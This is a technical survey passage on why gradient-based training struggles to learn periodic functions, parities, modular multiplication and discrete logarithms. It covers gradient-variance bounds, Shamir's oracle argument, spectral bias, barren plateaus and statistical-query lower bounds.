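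The sum of the ε(nr) is small when the frequency is high relative to the spread of the inputs. If w* is short, the copies of φ̂ for all directions lie close together around the origin, and one function can overlap with all of them. Narrow clusters of inputs have a similar effect because they make φ̂ wide. A cluster narrower than one period contains only a piece of the wave, which may be close to a straight line. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who restate the theorem alongside their parity result, therefore require Gaussian clusters to have variance at least of order 1/r in every direction.

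For standard Gaussian inputs, the summary exp(−Ω(min(d, r²))) omits a condition on ‖w*‖. The squared bump is narrow in each coordinate, but in d dimensions nearly all of its energy lies about √d/(4π) from the origin. So ε(r) is close to 1 until r exceeds that distance, and the bound is useful only when ‖w*‖ is above √d/(2π), which is about 0.9 for d = 30 and 16 for d = 10,000. The theorem doesn't prove that targets below this threshold are hard, though they may be, because the cosine landscape is flat in any dimension.

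The theorem also doesn't cover inputs spread evenly over an interval or a cube, because their density drops abruptly to zero at the edge, which gives φ̂ a long tail. On an interval, ε(r) shrinks only like 1/√r and the sum is infinite. Takhanov removes the Fourier condition and allows a wide range of losses. For two or more inputs and a target whose weights are Gaussian with spread R, he bounds the variance by the product of 1/R², a factor that depends on the model and loss, and a factor that depends on the input distribution. This bound is much weaker than an exponential one, and the last factor allows for special input distributions under which the gradient is informative.

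*On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) shows hardness for every statistical query algorithm, for networks with one hidden layer and inputs from any log-concave distribution, a family of single-peaked densities that includes Gaussians. Shamir's theorem covers only gradient-based methods but allows inputs that form many clusters. Neither result rules out every method of learning these targets. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that methods other than stochastic gradient descent can learn periodic functions efficiently.

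### Flatness and bad minima

A proof that every local minimum is global doesn't show how long gradient descent takes to reach one, as the cosine example illustrates. Many theorems are attempts to rule out bad local minima, which researchers long suspected were the main danger in training neural networks.

Furman and colleagues make the same point for tree tensor networks. Besides their result on minima with the smallest weight norm, they prove that from any imperfect setting of the weights, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss increasing along the way. This holds for every target the network can represent, including parity. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, also keeps the weight norm minimal if it starts that way, so the condition in their main theorem is not artificial.

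The difficulty with parity appears at the saddle point that they describe as "halfway" learned. Every entry of every tensor equals ½ there, so the network gives equal weight to "odd" and "even" on every input, as a learner with no information would. Similarly, the loss on the plain in the cosine landscape is that of a model uncorrelated with its target. They also prove that critical points other than global minima occur only where the network uses less than its full capacity, but they show that relaxing the proof's assumptions can allow bad local minima. They present flat saddles as a possible cause of slow learning, but do not prove that descent from a typical start passes near this one.

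For periodic targets, the shape of the objective also depends on the input distribution. Takhanov analyzes a cosine model with adjustable frequency and one input distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The objective has ripples whose height falls only in inverse proportion to the distance from the correct frequency, instead of vanishing like a Gaussian. These ripples create shallow local minima that are absent with Gaussian inputs, but in both cases the gradient is useful only close to the solution. In his experiments at moderate frequencies, training stagnated for many epochs (passes through the data) and then found a minimum within a few. He connects this phenomenon to the "barren plateaus" that physicists have described in quantum neural networks.

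Barzilai and Shamir analyze ordinary stochastic gradient descent on such a flat loss surface, with one fresh example per step. Each step moves a hidden unit's weights by a multiple of the current input x, and that multiple depends on the input and all the previous steps. If the multiples were fixed numbers, the weights would make a random walk with no preferred direction, and the cosine of their angle with w* would stay around 1/√d. The paper's main technical achievement is showing that the weights still behave much like such a walk despite this dependence, as long as rare, very large gradients do not dominate.

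They apply this to the target sin(u·x) with ‖u‖ = √d, which corresponds to ‖w*‖ = √d/(2π) in the notation used here. The network is a sum of hidden units, and the loss falls as the correlation between the network's output and the target rises. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between a single unit's weights and u, the population gradient for that unit is at most (1 + √d)·exp(−d(1 − ρ²)/2), or about 2 × 10^−21 for perpendicular weights and d = 100. If d is large enough and the step size is at most 1/d, then with high probability the loss stays exponentially close to its initial value for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds when the number of units is any fixed power of d, even if the units are sine waves of exactly the same form as the target.

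The result removes an important doubt about Shamir's argument, since the noise here is the real sampling noise of training rather than an error chosen to suit the proof. However, the guaranteed number of steps is modest at practical sizes. At d = 1,000, exp(d^(1/3)) is about 22,000 steps, which many training runs exceed. The 1/3 can be replaced by any constant below ½, but the proof still applies only above some unspecified dimension.

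### Easy targets with difficult inputs

Shamir's paper also examines the opposite case, in which the target is ordinary and the inputs may be awkward. The target is a small network that adds up n ReLU units and clips the total to lie between 0 and 1:

h(x) = min(1, [w₁·x]₊ + … + [w_n·x]₊).

The weight vectors can be anything, including random, as long as they are linearly independent and their lengths grow at most in proportion to d. In the published version of Shamir's paper, n has to grow faster than log d.

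An algorithm could learn a single known target just by returning it, so Shamir considers only linearly invariant algorithms. If we multiply every training input by the same invertible matrix, such an algorithm returns a predictor that gives the transformed inputs the same outputs as before. Gradient descent has this property for rotations, because the gradient with respect to a unit's weights is a multiple of the input. It has the property for all invertible matrices if the data are first whitened, a common step that transforms the inputs so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

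The theorem is that no linearly invariant algorithm can learn the target in polynomial time under every input distribution. In the proof, the columns of W* are the target's weight vectors, and the columns of W are those of any other network of the same form. Some invertible matrix M satisfies W = MᵀW*. The target network therefore has the same weighted sums at Mx as the other network has at x, so the labels are the same too. This means an invariant algorithm that learns the target under every distribution can learn every network of this form. That would include networks that represent intersections of half-spaces (regions bounded by several flat surfaces), which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had already shown are hard to learn.

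This hardness is less direct than that of periodic functions. It relies on the unproved assumption that no efficient algorithm can certify that random logical formulas of a certain type have no solution. It also guarantees only that each target has some input distribution on which it is hard to learn, and which may look nothing like real data. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) later dropped the restriction to invariant algorithms. Under the same kind of assumption, it shows that for various natural distributions of random weights, no efficient algorithm provably learns most of the resulting networks under every input distribution.

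Shamir concludes that neither well-behaved inputs nor well-behaved targets are enough on their own to make learning easy. An explanation of why networks train well in practice would have to combine assumptions about both. The positive results fit this. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) reviews earlier work and reports that the known efficient algorithms for ReLU networks handled only one hidden layer and made assumptions about the weights as well as the inputs. With more layers, even assumptions about both may not be enough. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) proves, again under a computational assumption, that networks with three nonlinear layers remain hard to learn when the inputs are Gaussian and small random changes to the weights have removed any special structure.

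## Does the difficulty remain in one dimension, in modular arithmetic and elsewhere?

Shamir's theorem relies on w* having many possible directions, so it does not cover waves with a single input. In that case only the frequency can be unknown, so the possible targets are waves ψ(ax) with different values of a. Some of these waves are correlated, so the proof for parities does not apply directly either.

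### Nearly orthogonal classes

Bessel's inequality requires exact orthogonality, but a similar bound holds when the correlations are small. Take n functions h₁, …, h_n, each with mean square at most 1, and suppose that |E_x[h_i h_j]| ≤ c for every pair of different functions. Let g be any other function, with mean square ‖g‖². Write s_i = E_x[h_i g] for its correlation with h_i, and S for the sum of the s_i². Since S = E_x[g · Σ_i s_i h_i], the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

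S² ≤ ‖g‖² · E_x[(Σ_i s_i h_i)²].

When we expand the square on the right, the terms with i = j add up to at most S. The other terms add up to at most c(Σ_i |s_i|)², which is at most cnS. So S² ≤ ‖g‖²(1 + cn)S, and dividing by nS gives

S/n ≤ ‖g‖² (1/n + c).

If g is the derivative of a model with respect to one weight, summing over the weights bounds the gradient variance by G²(1/n + c), where n is the number of targets and c is the limit on the correlations between them. When c = 0, this is the bound for orthogonal targets. When c is positive, the bound stays above cG² however many targets there are. For a million targets with correlations of up to 0.01, the bound is about G²/100, compared with G²/1,000,000 for orthogonal targets.

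A single strongly correlated pair is enough to make this bound weak. Square waves with frequencies 1 and 3, for example, have correlation 1/3, however many other frequencies the class contains. The Boas–Bellman inequality, which dates from the 1940s, avoids this by using all the correlations instead of the largest one:

S ≤ ‖g‖² (max_i ‖h_i‖² + √(Σ_{i≠j} E_x[h_i h_j]²)).

The proof is the same, except that it applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to all the terms with i ≠ j at once. Dividing by n makes the square root at most the root-mean-square correlation between two targets, so a few strongly correlated pairs add little to the bound as long as most pairs are nearly orthogonal.

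### Waves of unknown frequency

*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* applies this inequality to the waves h_a(x) = ψ(ax), where x is uniform between 0 and 1 and a is a random whole number from 0 to A − 1. The function ψ has period 1, mean zero and bounded variation. To estimate the typical correlation between two frequencies, the proof exchanges the roles of inputs and frequencies. The sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of frequencies equals the average of Q(x, y)² over two random inputs x and y, where

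Q(x, y) = Σ_a ψ(ax)ψ(ay).

As a runs from 0 to A − 1, the fractional parts of ax and ay define a sequence of points in the unit square. For almost every x and y these points spread evenly over the square, so positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Q is then typically of order √A instead of A, up to logarithmic factors, and the root-mean-square correlation is about 1/√A. The result is

Var ≤ C · G² · V² · (log A + 1)^(5/2) / √A,

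where V is the total variation of ψ over one period and C is a constant. The short form is Õ(1/√A), in which the tilde hides the logarithms. They are not negligible. Even if C and V were both 1, the bound would fall below G² only when A exceeded about 600,000.

The square root is unnecessary for a pure cosine. Cosines with different whole-number frequencies are orthogonal between 0 and 1, so Bessel's inequality gives a variance of order G²/A. The weaker theorem also covers square and sawtooth waves.

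Shamir's step from variance to iterations, which the next section derives, involves a cube root, so a variance bound of Õ(1/√A) gives a minimum of about A^(1/6) iterations. For a trillion possible frequencies, that minimum is only 100 iterations, while trying every frequency would take a trillion attempts. Even the sharper bound for cosines gives only A^(1/3), or 10,000 iterations.

A bound that holds for every model can't be very strong here unless it also limits G. A network with one first-layer cosine unit for each of the A possible frequencies can learn a cosine target in one step, just as one with a unit for every parity can learn a parity. With 1,000 frequencies, such a layer takes little compute. One-dimensional waves are therefore a serious obstacle only when the number of possible frequencies is enormous.

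### The wave experiment

The authors also trained networks to learn the sawtooth wave {ax}, the fractional part of ax, using five random values of a for each A. Each training set consisted of 1,000 points drawn uniformly between −100 and 100. The network had two hidden layers, with 64 and 128 ReLU units, and they trained it for 100 epochs with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. For large A, the mean squared error never fell below 1/12, which is the error of a network that always outputs ½.

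The theorem predicts this failure, but a shortage of data would also cause it. The interval contains 200a periods, so 1,000 points amount to 5/a per period. At a = 100 there is one point for every 20 periods, and a network that interpolates smoothly between neighbouring points can't recover the wave, however informative its gradients are.

The network was also too small for high frequencies. With one input, its two hidden layers can produce at most 8,385 linear pieces, while a sawtooth with a = 100 needs about 40,000 on this interval. Each batch contained all 1,000 points, so 100 epochs were only 100 training steps. The experiment cannot distinguish the effect of uninformative gradients from the effects of these other causes.

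### Spectral bias

High frequencies can also be slow to learn for a reason unrelated to the target being unknown. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that ReLU networks favour low-frequency functions, a tendency it calls spectral bias. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), two groups observed it at about the same time. During training, the network's Fourier coefficients come to match the target's in order from low to high frequency.

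Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′), where g(x) is again the derivative of the model's output with respect to its weights. In a very wide network trained with small steps, K hardly changes during training. The error then splits into one component for each eigenvector of K, and each component shrinks like exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the eigenvalue and t is the number of steps. In ordinary networks λ falls rapidly as frequency rises, so the network may not learn a target's fine detail within any practical training time.

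The kernel also shows how spectral bias differs from low gradient variance. The part of the population gradient that depends on the target h has squared length

‖E_x[h(x)g(x)]‖² = E_{x,x′}[h(x) K(x, x′) h(x′)].

If h is an eigenfunction of the kernel with mean square 1, this quantity is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues sum to E_x‖g(x)‖², which is at most G². Spectral bias describes how a particular network divides this sum among the frequencies, and a different network can divide it differently. The variance bound limits the sum itself, so for any network, n orthogonal targets of mean square 1 have an average share of at most G²/n.

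*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) supports the view that frequency alone does not determine the speed of learning. It studies models that learn to solve a discrete version of Poisson's equation. When the eigenvectors of the kernel are sine waves, the remaining error concentrates at high frequencies. In dense networks, each eigenvector mixes many frequencies, and the error is equally large at all frequencies. The relative error is still larger at high frequencies, but only because the true solution is small there.

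### Fourier features

Tancik and colleagues counter spectral bias by replacing the input coordinates x with cos(2πb_j·x) and sin(2πb_j·x) for a set of frequency vectors b_j. This raises the eigenvalues at high frequencies.

In one experiment, the network trained on a quarter of the pixels in an image and then predicted the colour of other pixels from their positions. With 256 random frequency vectors, the average score on natural images rose by 6.3 decibels, a roughly fourfold cut in squared error. On images of text, the gain was 12 decibels, or a sixteenfold cut. The spread of the frequencies has to suit the image, since low frequencies alone leave it blurred and very high ones add false detail. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) add adjustable weights for the different frequencies and report faster learning of high-frequency components than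 in comparison networks with the same features.

The features have to include suitable frequencies from the start. When Tancik and colleagues let Adam adjust the frequency vectors b_j along with the other weights, the vectors hardly moved and the results did not improve. This fits the loss landscape for learning a cosine, where the gradient with respect to the frequency is useful only very close to the right value.

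With few inputs, it is easy to cover all the relevant frequencies. Suppose the inputs fill a unit cube and each entry of the frequency vector b is a whole number between −10 and 10. We get the following numbers of frequency vectors if we leave out the constant and count b and −b once, because they give the same cosine.

| Inputs (d) | Different cosines |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 220 |
| 3 | 4,630 |
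| 30 | 2 × 10^39 |

In low dimensions, a random sample of frequencies can replace the full set. Tancik and colleagues attribute this to the deep network that takes the features as input, which spreads the effect of each frequency to nearby ones. With 30 inputs, however, nearly all frequency vectors have no close neighbour in any sample of feasible size.

*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) uses a general form of this counting argument. Any r fixed features span at most r dimensions, so if a class contains n orthogonal targets of mean square 1, the features can capture on average at most a fraction r/n of a target's mean square. For certain ridge functions with a random direction, *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the average squared correlation with any fixed function f is at most ‖f‖²exp(−cd).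 Both papers use these facts to show the limits of models with fixed features and trained output weights. The gradient-variance bounds also apply to networks that train their features.

### Multiplication by a secret number

Modular multiplication is a discrete version of the sawtooth wave. Let p be a prime and let a be a secret whole number between 1 and p − 1. The label of a whole number x is the remainder of ax after division by p, written ax mod p. This equals p times the fractional part of ax/p.

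A learner designed for this rule needs only one example. If p = 11 and the input 3 has the label 10, the secret a is 10 divided by 3 modulo 11. Since 3 · 4 = 12 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4, so a = 10 · 4 mod 11 = 7. Euclid's algorithm does such divisions quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* proves that the gradient contains little information about the multiplier a in ax mod p when p is large. If we rescale the labels to have mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient variance is at most of order G² log p/√p. A similar bound holds if the label is a single binary digit of ax mod p.

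The proof again uses the Boas–Bellman inequality, because some of the targets are strongly correlated. For any x between 1 and p − 1, the remainders of ax and (p − a)x add up to p, which is odd, so exactly one of them is odd. The multipliers a and p − a therefore give opposite last digits on every input. Their correlation is −1, so the simpler bound, with c = 1, would be useless. But the correlation between two multipliers depends only on their ratio modulo p, and the average squared correlation over all ratios is at most of order log²p/p.

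Ignoring constants and logarithms, the resulting minimum is about p^(1/6) iterations, which is 3 for a prime near 1,000 and 7 × 10^12 for a 256-bit prime. Trying every multiplier would take up to p − 1 attempts.

The authors also measured the gradients directly, for the last binary digit and primes between 300 and 3,000. They used a network with 1,000 sigmoid units per hidden layer and 20 random initialisations. For each initialisation, they computed how much the gradient varied with a, relative to the model's mean squared derivative. This ratio fell roughly like 1/p, faster than the proven rate of 1/√p. The test involves no training, so a lack of training time cannot explain the result, but it covers only random initial weights.

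*Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) contains a lemma that explains the faster decline for the last digit. The lemma shows that the square matrix with entries (−1)^(jk mod p), for j and k from 1 to p − 1, lengthens any vector by a factor of at most order √p · ln p. The paper uses this to bound the typical correlation between targets. Each row of the matrix is one of the targets, so multiplying the matrix by a derivative g gives the correlations of g with all the targets, up to a factor of p − 1. Applied to g in this way, the lemma bounds the variance by order G² ln²p/p without the Boas–Bellman inequality, and raises the minimum number of iterations to about p^(1/3).

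### The discrete logarithm

In a cyclic group, combining a base element a with itself enough times produces any element of the group. The number of times is that element's discrete logarithm to base a. Many cryptographic systems depend on this number being hard to compute in groups such as the points on an elliptic curve.

Takhanov and colleagues use the parity of the discrete logarithm, with a random base a, as the target. They bound the gradient variance by order G² ln p/√p in every cyclic group of prime order p. For addition modulo p, the logarithm of x is x divided by a modulo p, so the target is again the last binary digit of a modular product. All cyclic groups of order p have the same structure, so the correlations between targets are the same in each.

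Low gradient variance therefore doesn't show that a problem is hard for other methods. The same bound holds for elliptic curves and for addition modulo p, and in the additive case Euclid's algorithm finds the logarithm almost at once. The paper describes its result as provable security against gradient-based attacks. However, it guarantees security for only about p^(1/6) iterations, while the best general algorithms it cites find the logarithm in about √p steps.

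They also trained a network with 1,000 units in each hidden layer on addition modulo p, using 3,500 random examples for 2,000 epochs. It succeeded less often as p grew, perhaps partly because memorising the training data helps less when p is large. When p is near 1,000, about 97 per cent of the test inputs also occur in the training data, but when p has 20 bits, less than 1 per cent do.

### Grokking

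Networks do learn modular multiplication in some experiments on grokking, or delayed generalisation. The network usually receives both factors as inputs. It trains on part of the multiplication table modulo a small prime, such as 97, and has to predict the rest. *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* reports that the loss typically fluctuates around one value for a long time, or the network overfits, before training abruptly reaches a good solution. The delay depends strongly on the initial weights, and for larger primes this sudden improvement does not occur.

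When both factors are inputs, there is no secret multiplier and only one possible target function, so the bound for a secret multiplier cannot explain the delay in grokking. The paper lists the connection between grokking and the flat gradients it describes as an open problem. Learning attacks on lattice cryptography are closer to the paper's setting because their multipliers form a secret vector.

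### Barren plateaus in quantum circuits

Physicists ran into a similar problem when they began to train quantum circuits. Such a circuit applies operations with adjustable angles to qubits (quantum bits), and the training objective is the average result of a measurement. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard definition of a barren plateau, in which the variance of the output or of its derivatives, taken over random angles, shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits.

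For certain deep circuits whose measurement involves all the qubits, the variance of the derivative is of order 2^(−q) for q qubits, so a typical derivative is about 2^(−q/2). Averaging N measurements leaves an error of about 1/√N, so detecting the derivative takes about 2^q measurements, or a billion for 30 qubits. Detecting the signal of a 30-bit parity required a batch of about the same size.

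The variance in this definition is over the circuit's angles with the task fixed, whereas for parities it is over the targets with the weights fixed. On a barren plateau, the gradient itself is close to zero at nearly every setting of the angles, but for parities it need not be.

Barren plateaus also depend more on the design of the circuit. Remedies in use include objectives that involve only a few qubits, special initial angles and training one layer at a time. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of cause. The measured quantity may be nearly constant, or the circuit may lose the effect of a changed angle before the measurement, for instance by spreading it to qubits that do not influence the result.

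### Parity in physical data

Parity is also hard to learn when a network has to imitate unlabelled data. In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) train networks to generate bit strings from a given distribution. In the simplest hard case, the distribution is uniform over all strings with an even number of ones. Any d − 1 of the d bits then look like independent coin flips, so the rule can be detected only by looking at all d bits together.

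A small model illustrates the flat gradient. It is a chain-shaped tensor network that generates bit strings with an even number of ones, then flips each bit with probability r. Training has to reduce r to zero, but the gradient is roughly proportional to (1 − 2r)^d, where d is the number of bits. For 49 bits and r = 0.25, this factor is about 2 × 10^−15.

This case has only two candidates, "even" and "odd", so the number of orthogonal targets does not explain the difficulty. Kumar and colleagues prove that the problem is hard for learners given only approximate averages of functions that each depend on a few bits. They argue that training behaves like such a learner in several settings, partly because networks tend to learn local patterns first.

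The experiments use the toric code, a scheme for protecting quantum information. Its check bits signal errors, and each error flips two of them, so the number of signals is always even. When errors are rare, the signals come in close pairs, which a network can learn as a local pattern. Above an error rate of 10.9 per cent, the pairs are no longer recognisable, and a convolutional network trained on a 7 × 7 grid of check bits failed to learn that the number of signals is even.

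## How many iterations does a small gradient variance force?

The variance bounds hold only at weights chosen without knowledge of the target, so they leave open whether a tiny signal could build up over a long run. Shamir's theorem on the number of iterations rules this out if the learner receives slightly inaccurate gradients.

### An oracle for approximate gradients

Suppose the learner can get gradients only from an oracle. In each iteration, the learner chooses a weight setting w, and the oracle returns a vector within distance ε of the true gradient ∇F_h(w). The learner sees no examples, but it can use the returned vectors in any way. Gradient descent, momentum methods and Adam all fit this description.

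Let V be an upper bound on the gradient variance at every weight setting, and let ε be the cube root of V. Shamir proves that, for any p between 0 and 1, there is an oracle with accuracy ε for which, with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of target, the learner's output after p/ε iterations does not depend on the target.

Let m(w) be the average of ∇F_h(w) over all the targets in the class. The oracle in the proof returns m(w), which is the same for every target, whenever the true gradient lies within ε of m(w). Otherwise it returns the true gradient. In both cases, the error is at most ε.

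Now fix the learner's random choices in advance, and imagine a run in which every answer is m(w). The target plays no part in this run, so the learner visits the same points w₁, w₂, … whatever the target is. At each of these points, Chebyshev's inequality gives

Pr(‖∇F_h(w_t) − m(w_t)‖ > ε) ≤ V/ε² = ε³/ε² = ε.

(The printed proof mistakenly bounds the variance by ε instead of ε³.) The probability that the true gradient is too far from the average at any of the first T points is therefore at most Tε. If this never happens, the real run coincides with the imagined one, and the output does not depend on the target. Setting T = p/ε makes the probability of such a deviation at most p.

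Such an output is useless for predicting parities. By Bessel's inequality, a fixed predictor with values ±1 has a mean squared correlation of at most 2^(−d) with a random parity on d bits. When d = 30, its accuracy typically differs from 50 per cent by about 0.0015 percentage points.

The theorem uses the largest value of G over all weight settings, but the proof needs a bound only along the imagined run. For parities and the squared loss, that run is almost identical to training with every label set to zero. The proof therefore still works if the derivative is huge at weight settings far from that run.

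### Numbers for parities

For parities, V = G²/2^d, so the theorem guarantees p(2^d/G²)^(1/3) uninformative iterations. With G = 1 and p = 0.01, this gives the following iteration counts.

| Bits (d) | Gradient error ε | Iterations that reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 60 | 10^−6 | 10,000 |
| 90 | 9 × 10^−10 | 11 million |
| 120 | 9 × 10^−13 | 11 billion |

This bound is a serious obstacle at 90 bits, but at 30 bits it requires only 10 iterations. Accepting a failure probability of one half raises that to only 512, and using a more realistic G of 13 lowers it from 10 to about 2. Yet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained their 30-bit networks for up to 50,000 iterations without success.

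Part of the weakness comes from the cube root, which results from using the same number for the gradient error and the chance of a revealing answer. If the error is a separate number τ, each answer reveals something with probability at most V/τ², and the guarantee becomes pτ²/V iterations, which for parities is p(τ/G)²·2^d. With G = 1 and an error of 10^−7, roughly the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, this gives 120 billion iterations at 90 bits, about 100 at 60 bits and none at 30.

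Shamir defends the oracle as a realistic model of a computer with finite precision, since ε is smaller than machine precision for moderately large problems. For parities with G = 1, ε falls to 10^−7 when the input has about 70 bits. For shorter inputs, the theorem requires a larger error than rounding produces, so the error must come from another source.

For periodic functions on Gaussian mixtures, the variance shrinks exponentially in min(d, r²), so the required number of iterations still grows exponentially, and the cube root only divides the exponent by three. The cube root weakens the bound more when the variance shrinks slowly, as it does for waves of unknown frequency.

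### Sampling noise at 30 bits

In practice, the larger error comes from estimating gradients from a batch of examples. With B examples, this sampling noise is about G/√B, where G is the typical length of the model's derivative. The signal for a 30-bit parity is typically at most G/2^15, so the noise falls to about that size only when the batch has about a billion (2^30) examples.

With a batch of 32 examples, the noise is about 5,800 times the signal, and with a million examples it is still 33 times the signal. A run of 50,000 iterations with batches of 1,000 uses 50 million examples. Even if the weights stayed fixed and the learner averaged all the gradients, the noise would still be 4.6 times the signal.

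If we treat the sampling noise as an oracle error of size τ = G/√B, the lower bound of p(τ/G)²·2^d iterations becomes p·2^d/B. Multiplying by the batch size B gives p·2^d, so the bound applies to the total number of examples, however the learner divides them into batches. For 30 bits and p = ½, the bound is about 540 million examples, ten times as many as in the run above.

This calculation makes sampling noise a plausible cause of the failure at 30 bits, but it isn't a proof. The signal pushes all the weights in one coordinated direction while the noise scatters over thousands, so if the signal's direction stayed the same for long enough, small pushes could add up even with much smaller batches. Also, unlike an oracle's error, sampling noise depends on the labels and therefore contains information about the target. Barzilai and Shamir's theorem for periodic functions does handle true sampling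 noise.

### Statistical queries

Learning theorists had studied learners that receive only approximate averages long before Shamir's theorem. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) introduced the statistical query (SQ) model, in which the learner submits a function χ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. An oracle returns the average of χ over random labelled examples, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. The learner never sees an individual example. *Characterizing SQ-learnability* (Blum, 2022) describes a query for the error rate of the learner's current hypothesis, where χ is 1 when the hypothesis mislabels x and 0 otherwise.

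Kearns was looking for algorithms that tolerate wrong labels, and he proved that any class learnable from statistical queries is also learnable when a random fraction of the labels is wrong, even if that fraction is close to one half. Almost every class known to be learnable from clean examples turned out to be learnable from statistical queries too. The notable exception was parity functions, which Kearns proved no efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm can learn. This result does not apply to Gaussian elimination, because it works with individual examples, each of which gives it an exact equation. As *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem* points out, hardness results in the SQ model do not depend on unproved assumptions about computation, unlike many other hardness results in learning theory.

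Each entry of a gradient is the average of a function of one labelled example, so it corresponds to a statistical query (SQ) once we scale it to the right range. For the squared loss, the j-th entry is the average of (p_w(x) − y)g_j(x). Gradient descent on N weights for T steps therefore makes NT queries. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015) showed in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* that SQ algorithms can carry out gradient methods this way. Their analysis assumes a convex objective, which neural networks don't have, but translating a single gradient into queries doesn't require convexity.

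Malach and Shalev-Shwartz give a short proof that parities are hard in this model. When labels are ±1, any query splits into two parts:

χ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), with a(x) = ½[χ(x, 1) + χ(x, −1)] and b(x) = ½[χ(x, 1) − χ(x, −1)].

The average of a(x) is the same for every target, so the learner can compute it if it knows the input distribution. Only the correlation E_x[h(x)b(x)] depends on the target. The squares of these correlations average at most 2^(−d) over all parities, so at most a fraction 2^(−d)/τ² of the parities can have a correlation of τ or more with b. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so if the oracle always answers zero, each query rules out at most that fraction of the parities. The learner therefore needs at least τ²·2^d − 1 queries to guarantee an accuracy above ½ + τ/2 for every parity.

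For 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, the SQ bound is about 10^24 queries. For 30 bits it is only 1,073, fewer than the roughly 9,600 entries in a single gradient of the 30-bit network. So the SQ bound, like Shamir's, is weak at that size unless the tolerance is much larger.

### The SQ dimension

Parities are exactly orthogonal, but the same reasoning works for any class that contains many nearly uncorrelated functions. The SQ dimension of a class is the largest number s such that it contains s functions with pairwise correlations all between −1/s and 1/s. In 1994, Blum, Furst and colleagues showed in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* that this number determines whether SQ algorithms can do better than guessing. If it grows faster than any power of d, no efficient SQ algorithm can beat guessing by a useful margin.

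If the SQ dimension is small, a learner can easily gain a slight advantage over random guessing. For dimension s, there is a list of at most s functions in the class such that every other target has a correlation of magnitude above 1/(s + 1) with at least one of them. The learner can query these correlations one by one and return the function with the strongest correlation, reversing its sign if the correlation is negative.

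The class of all parities on d bits has SQ dimension 2^d, and the class of parities over exactly k bits has SQ dimension "d choose k". When k is small, a learner can query the target's correlation with each candidate parity.

*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* extends the SQ result to waves of unknown frequency. The paper starts from its earlier bound on the sum of squared correlations between the targets and joins two targets by a line if their correlation is at most 1/s. If no s targets were all joined to one another, Turán's theorem from graph theory would limit the number of lines. Many pairs would then have a correlation above 1/s, and the sum of squares would exceed the bound. For waves with values ±1 and A possible frequencies, the SQ dimension is therefore at least of order A^(1/3), up to logarithms. For the last binary digit of ax mod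 p, where p is now the prime, it is at least of order p^(1/3).

These bounds show that the difficulty extends beyond gradients. The paper cites an older bound by Yang for a secret vector of n numbers modulo p. That bound grows like p^((n−1)/2), so it is trivial for a single multiplier, where n = 1.

### Random noise instead of an adversary

An oracle that hides the signal whenever it can is a pessimistic model of training, because rounding and sampling do not aim to hide anything. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon replace the adversary with random noise. Each step of their algorithm averages the gradient over a batch of B fresh examples, with every derivative clipped to a fixed range, and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. They show that

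accuracy ≤ ½ + (JF/σ)·(1/B + CP)^(1/4),

where CP is the cross-predictability of the class and JF is a quantity they call the junk flow. Accuracy here means the probability of labelling a random input correctly when the target is random too.

Cross-predictability is the average squared correlation between two targets h and h′ drawn independently from the class:

CP = E_{h,h′}[(E_x[h(x)h′(x)])²].

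For parities with uniform inputs, the inner average is 1 if the two draws give the same parity and 0 otherwise. CP is therefore the probability of drawing the same parity twice, which is 2^(−d) when drawing from all parities and 1 over "d choose k" when drawing only from parities of k bits. The table gives some values for 100 bits.

| Class of parities on 100 bits | Cross-predictability |
|---|---|
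| Over exactly 3 bits | 6 × 10^−6 |
| Over exactly 10 bits | 6 × 10^−14 |
| Over exactly 50 bits | 10^−29 |
| Over any number of bits | 8 × 10^−31 |

The term 1/B appears because unrelated targets can look correlated on a finite batch. The product of two different parities is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average over B random inputs has a mean square of 1/B instead of zero. For 30 bits, 1/B equals CP when B = 2^30, which is also the batch size at which sampling noise falls to the level of the signal.

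Abbe and Sandon define the junk flow by running the same algorithm on junk data, in which every label is an independent coin flip. The junk flow is the sum, over all steps of this run, of the step size times the length of the gradient. It depends on the network, its initial weights and the training schedule, but not on the target.

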